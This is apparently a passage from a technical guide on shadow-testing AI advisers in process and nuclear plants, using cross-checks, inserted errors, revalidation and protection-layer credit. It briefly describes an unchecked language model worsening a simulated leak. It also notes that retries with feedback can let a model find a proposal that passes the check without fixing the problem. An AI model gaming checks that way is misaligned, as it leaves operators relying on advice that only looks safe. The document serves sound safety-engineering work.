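The plant should run the AI adviser beside the existing tool before anyone acts on the AI's output. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this parallel deployment in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025). The existing tool remains the official one, so the AI's mistakes have no consequences while staff learn how to use the AI. Differences between the two may also expose weaknesses in the existing practice. The IAEA warns that developers usually need to plan for parallel deployment from the start, and that the design choices involved may limit what the AI can do.

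For each comparison, plant staff should record the time, the operating conditions, both tools' inputs, software versions and forecasts, and the outcome. If the AI recommends 356 °C and the operator stays at 350 °C, staff can't observe what would have happened at 356 °C, so both tools also need to forecast the results of the settings that operators actually choose. These forecasts cover only the plant's usual operating conditions. To test the tools outside them, engineers may need to make small deliberate changes, such as the earlier step to 353 °C.

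The number of comparisons in each kind of operation matters more than the number of weeks. Even if the tools were never both wrong in 60 independent comparisons during start-ups, the true rate of double errors could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Repeated comparisons within one start-up are not independent, so a plant that starts up twice a year would need 30 years to collect 60 independent ones. Such a plant would do better to leave start-ups outside the approved range.

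It makes sense to start live advice with recommendations whose failure would have minor consequences. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on trying out AI proposals with nuclear companies, suggests using early operation to measure how often an AI raises false alarms or misses something. Operators would begin with strict controls and relax those that prove unnecessary. *Process safety in the era of AI* (Selvam, Raja and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar progression from shadow running to advice and then to controlled execution. Its performance measures include response time and the cost of false alarms.

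### Inserting known errors

Shadow running may turn up few serious errors, so engineers also need to insert some. They can replay recorded data through both tools, mixing unaltered cases with cases that contain known faults, such as an AI forecast lowered by 5 degrees, a stuck sensor or a day-old laboratory result. The catch rate is the share of inserted errors that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered cases that it flags.

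The table shows the expected results of a hypothetical check that flags any gap more than 4 degrees from its average. In normal running, the gap has a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

| Inserted error | Movement of the gap | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% |
| AI forecast 3 degrees too low | 3 degrees | 31% |
| AI forecast 5 degrees too low | 5 degrees | 69% |
| AI forecast 10 degrees too low | 10 degrees | Over 99% |
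| Shared inlet sensor 10 degrees wrong | 1 degree | 7% |

This check catches almost all 10-degree forecasting errors but misses 93% of 10-degree faults in the shared sensor. A test using only those forecasting errors would therefore overstate how reliable the check is. Engineers should publish a separate catch rate for each kind and size of error.

If the check catches every inserted error, 29 errors are enough to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of errors like them. If it misses one, the test needs 46. Engineers should withhold some of the test cases from the people who tune the tools, or the tools may catch only the errors in the test.

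Replays measure only the software. To find out how often operators act on a flag, the plant can insert errors into exercises on a training simulator. The IAEA describes a similar test for the whole system, with representative users in a realistic setting. Nobody should put false advice into a live control room unless something reliably blocks the resulting set-point change.

### What published trials show

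Vyas and Mercangöz ran an inserted-error test on their rule-based filter, but not on a comparison of forecasts. A test program made a deliberately unacceptable proposal in each of their 20 fault scenarios. The filter blocked 12 of them: four attempts to bypass a safety function, six requests for emergency measures without the required evidence, and two set-point changes that skipped steps in the procedure. The other eight got through. Even if the 20 cases were a random sample, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The researchers warn against treating the result as a statistical estimate of safety performance.

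Recent accounts from industry contain even less information about catch rates. The two applications in ONR's report are proposals, not results from operating plants. In one, an AI picks out particular items of radioactive waste by sight, and a gamma detector that doesn't use AI then verifies their radioactivity. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items. The present process combines human inspection with gamma checks and puts no waste in the wrong category, a record the companies want to keep. ONR gives no catch rate for the detector. If the detector checks only the items that the AI picks out, it can't find the roughly 20% that the AI misses.

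The other proposal, an AI that looks for weld defects in radiographs, has the same weakness. A radiographer would review every image where the AI found a defect needing action, but only a sample of the images it cleared. The AI's target is to detect 90% of such defects. If it detected exactly 90% and the radiographer reviewed a tenth of the cleared images, about 9% of the defects would still get through. Similarly, if an AI adviser wrongly reports that a pump is healthy, the operator has no recommendation to question. A cross-check therefore has to cover advice to do nothing as well as advice to act.

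The IAEA says that parallel deployment has helped with AI-assisted ultrasonic inspection, but gives no figures. Kaufmann and colleagues do not report a catch rate for the weeks when the Borouge optimiser ran in advisory mode. A plant cannot estimate from these accounts how many errors its own cross-check is likely to catch, so it has to measure this itself.

### What to do when the tools disagree

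The plant should write down the response to a disagreement before live advice begins. Most responses combine a few basic actions.

| Action | When it is suitable | What the procedure should specify |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the present settings | The change is optional and the plant is stable | How long to hold, and what ends the hold |
| Take a field reading | A wrong input could explain the gap | Which instrument to read, and who reads it |
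| Escalate | The reading doesn't settle the matter, or the action exceeds the operator's authority | Whom to call, and how soon they must respond |
| Revert | The plant has already made the change and isn't responding as forecast | Which earlier settings to restore, and how quickly |

For the reactor's 5-degree gap, the operator would hold the inlet at 350 °C and have someone check its temperature with a separate thermometer. If the reading was right, the operator would call the process engineer. If the engineer approved a trial at 353 °C and the outlet rose above both forecasts, the operator would return the inlet to 350 °C.

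Holding needs a time limit, because a plant can still stop if nothing is done. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a drum that collects liquid from the top of the column began to leak. With no intervention, the plant stopped after about 36 minutes. When a language model acted without a check, it lowered the drum's level set point, which drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped after about 13 minutes. The digital twin selected a lower feed rate and a higher temperature at the top of the column, which kept the plant running until the simulated leak ended.

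The two tools may also agree on the cause of a problem but disagree on the remedy. For this reason, *ADMITBench* evaluates the diagnosis and the action separately. It also limits the AI's authority to propose actions. Poor evidence or abnormal conditions can reduce that authority, but the AI cannot increase it by arguing that a bigger intervention is necessary. An operator's procedure could apply the same rule by requiring the check even when the AI's advice sounds confident or urgent.

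A plant should not keep asking the AI adviser for new recommendations until one passes. If the check passes 10% of bad recommendations and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of four bad recommendations passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Vyas and Mercangöz allowed up to four proposals per decision and told the model why each had failed. This feedback can improve the proposals, but it can also help the model find one that passes the check without solving the problem. A plant that allows retries should measure the catch rate for the whole series of attempts.

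### Rechecking after changes

Retraining an AI adviser can invalidate earlier test results. Adelard explains that changing the training data, model or training process can alter an AI's behaviour unpredictably, even in areas that seem unrelated to the change. The effects of changing conventional software are usually easier to trace. After each retraining, the plant should therefore rerun the full set of inserted errors, replay old cases and begin a new period of shadow running.

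Changes to the plant can also require repeat tests. ONR accepts that not every change calls for complete revalidation, but wants companies to assess how each one affects the AI's inputs, its behaviour and the safety functions that depend on it. For example, a replaced inlet sensor might need only the sensor tests, while a new catalyst would affect both tools' forecasts at every temperature. ONR also expects supplier contracts to support traceable updates. Otherwise, a supplier could change the AI without the company knowing it needed to repeat its tests.

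Some changes happen too gradually to trigger a review. The IAEA gives the example of an AI that sorts a nuclear plant's problem reports by severity. As staff leave, their replacements may write in a different style, and the AI may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it or the equipment. The IAEA recommends periodic tests. A plant could repeat its test with inserted errors every few months, using recent data.

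### Layer of protection analysis

If a cross-check stops dangerous advice, a plant may want to count it in its safety calculations. Layer of protection analysis estimates how often an accident will happen by starting with the frequency of the initial fault and multiplying by the probability that each safeguard fails:

accident frequency = frequency of the initial fault × probability that safeguard 1 fails × probability that safeguard 2 fails × …

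A safeguard that fails one time in ten makes the accident ten times less frequent, but only if it still fails one time in ten when the initial fault has happened and the other safeguards have failed. A safeguard that meets this condition is an independent protection layer.

In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025), Chambers, a researcher at HSE, gives the illustrative example of an AI-driven vehicle that carries materials around a factory. As its surroundings gradually change, the vehicle's training becomes out of date, and it makes a navigation error that could cause a collision. Chambers assumes this error happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Four safeguards could prevent the collision.

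| Safeguard | Assumed probability of failure | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI that detects unusual behaviour and stops the vehicle | 0.1 | May have learned from similar data to the main AI |
| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 | The operator may be tired or slow to respond |
| Separate collision-avoidance system using laser sensors | 0.01 | Different sensors and algorithm make a shared failure less likely |
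| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software, but someone has to press it |

Multiplying these figures gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one collision in a million years. The target is one in 100,000 years, so the design appears to be ten times better than necessary.

But Chambers warns that the AI safeguard may share a failure with the main AI. If the safeguard always fails when the main AI does, its probability of failure is 1 instead of 0.1, and the collision frequency is one in 100,000 years, exactly the target. If the two shared a failure only half the time, and the safeguard failed in a tenth of the other cases, its probability of failure would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the frequency would be 5.5 collisions per million years.

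The operator creates another dependency. If the same person has to use both the remote override and the emergency stop, a moment's inattention could cause both to fail. They would then fail together one time in ten instead of one in a hundred. If the AI safeguard also failed, the frequency would rise to one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target. The presentation's figures are illustrative assumptions that leave out hardware faults and do not represent HSE policy.

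### Should an operator's comparison count as a protection layer?

There is a reasonable case for giving a cross-check some credit. HSE typically assumes that an operator's response in a well-designed system fails one time in ten, and checking a planned set-point change can be easier than responding to an alarm because the operator has more time. Engineers can also measure how often the check catches bad advice, a measurement that many other human safeguards lack. Leaving the check out would give a plant no credit for separate sensors, a well-kept model or regular tests.

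However, a failure rate of one in ten is harder to achieve than it looks, because the two tools may be wrong at the same time. In the earlier invented example, when the AI adviser was wrong, the conventional tool that erred equally often in all conditions was also wrong 10% of the time, but the one that struggled in unusual conditions was wrong 53% of the time.

The operator then has to act on the disagreement. If operators respond correctly to 90% of flags, the check works in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases with the even tool and fails in 19%. With the other tool, it fails in 58%. If operators responded correctly to 95% of flags, the tool would have to catch about 95% of errors for the whole check to fail no more than one time in ten. To demonstrate that catch rate with 95% confidence, the tool would have to catch all 59 inserted errors in a test.

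Other safeguards may depend on the same operator. If one distracted person might miss both the cross-check and the reactor's high-temperature alarm, the plant could not safely multiply the credits for the two. The alarm and the cross-check may also rely on the same outlet sensor.

The calculation also needs an estimate of how frequently the AI gives dangerous advice. CNSC, ONR and NRC say that there is currently no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. A plant can count errors during shadow running, but the error rate may not hold after retraining or in conditions that are new to the AI. If the frequency is uncertain, the final result is too, however well engineers have tested the check.

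*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) offers a different way to classify the check. Engineers at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, where all three work, distinguish equipment that prevents accidents from safety-critical tasks that people perform, usually to support that equipment. An AI that helps with such a task affects how well people perform it. A cross-check could fit the same category, in which case it would make the operator's existing task more reliable but would not add a separate safeguard to the multiplication. Ringstad and colleagues also criticise current approaches to AI risk for relying too heavily on people as the final barrier.

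On balance, a plant should normally give an operator's comparison no credit as an independent protection layer. It could make an exception for planned changes and credit the comparison with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, if tests with deliberately inserted errors supported that figure. The conventional tool would also need separate sensors, the control system would have to refuse the new set point until the operator had completed the comparison, and no other credited safeguard could depend on that operator. A plant that can't meet these conditions can still use the comparison to avoid lost production and unnecessary shutdowns.

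### When hard limits or a shutdown must do the work

A cross-check is the wrong safeguard when a dangerous change could develop faster than the operator can compare two answers, when both tools depend on a sensor that nobody can verify in time, or when one missed error could cause a serious accident. In these cases, equipment that works without the operator has to keep the process safe.

The simplest option is to limit what the AI's advice can change. Adelard suggests that some AI failures are tolerable if conventional software or physical constraints keep every possible output within a range that engineers have shown to be safe. These limits would protect the plant just as well if the advice were random, so operators still need evidence that the AI is useful.

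The reactor's control system could reject any inlet set point above 355 °C. At that limit, the heat balance predicts an outlet temperature of about 394 °C, or 398 °C if the feed contained 10% more reactant, both below the 400 °C alarm. The cap would also block the AI adviser's recommendation of 356 °C, so the plant would lose some product if the AI's forecast was right.

Even this cap depends on the inlet sensor. If the sensor read 10 degrees low, the feed could reach 365 °C while the screen showed 355 °C. By the heat balance, the outlet would then reach about 414 °C with the normal feed and 419 °C with the richer one. Only the automatic shutdown at 415 °C would catch the second case, and it would need an outlet sensor that neither the controller nor the two advisory tools used.

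Bad advice can cause harm even when a plant has an automatic shutdown. The three regulators give the example of an AI that recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine. The turbine might then trip more often, which would shut down the reactor and place more demands on its safety systems. If an AI adviser doubles the number of times a plant needs its shutdown system, the expected number of accidents also doubles unless engineers make the system more reliable.

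When no conventional system can prevent the consequences of an AI failure, and those consequences are severe, the regulators say AI may be very hard to justify. They also say it may not be the appropriate solution where it complicates an otherwise straightforward system. In these cases, the plant should keep using the simpler tool on its own.
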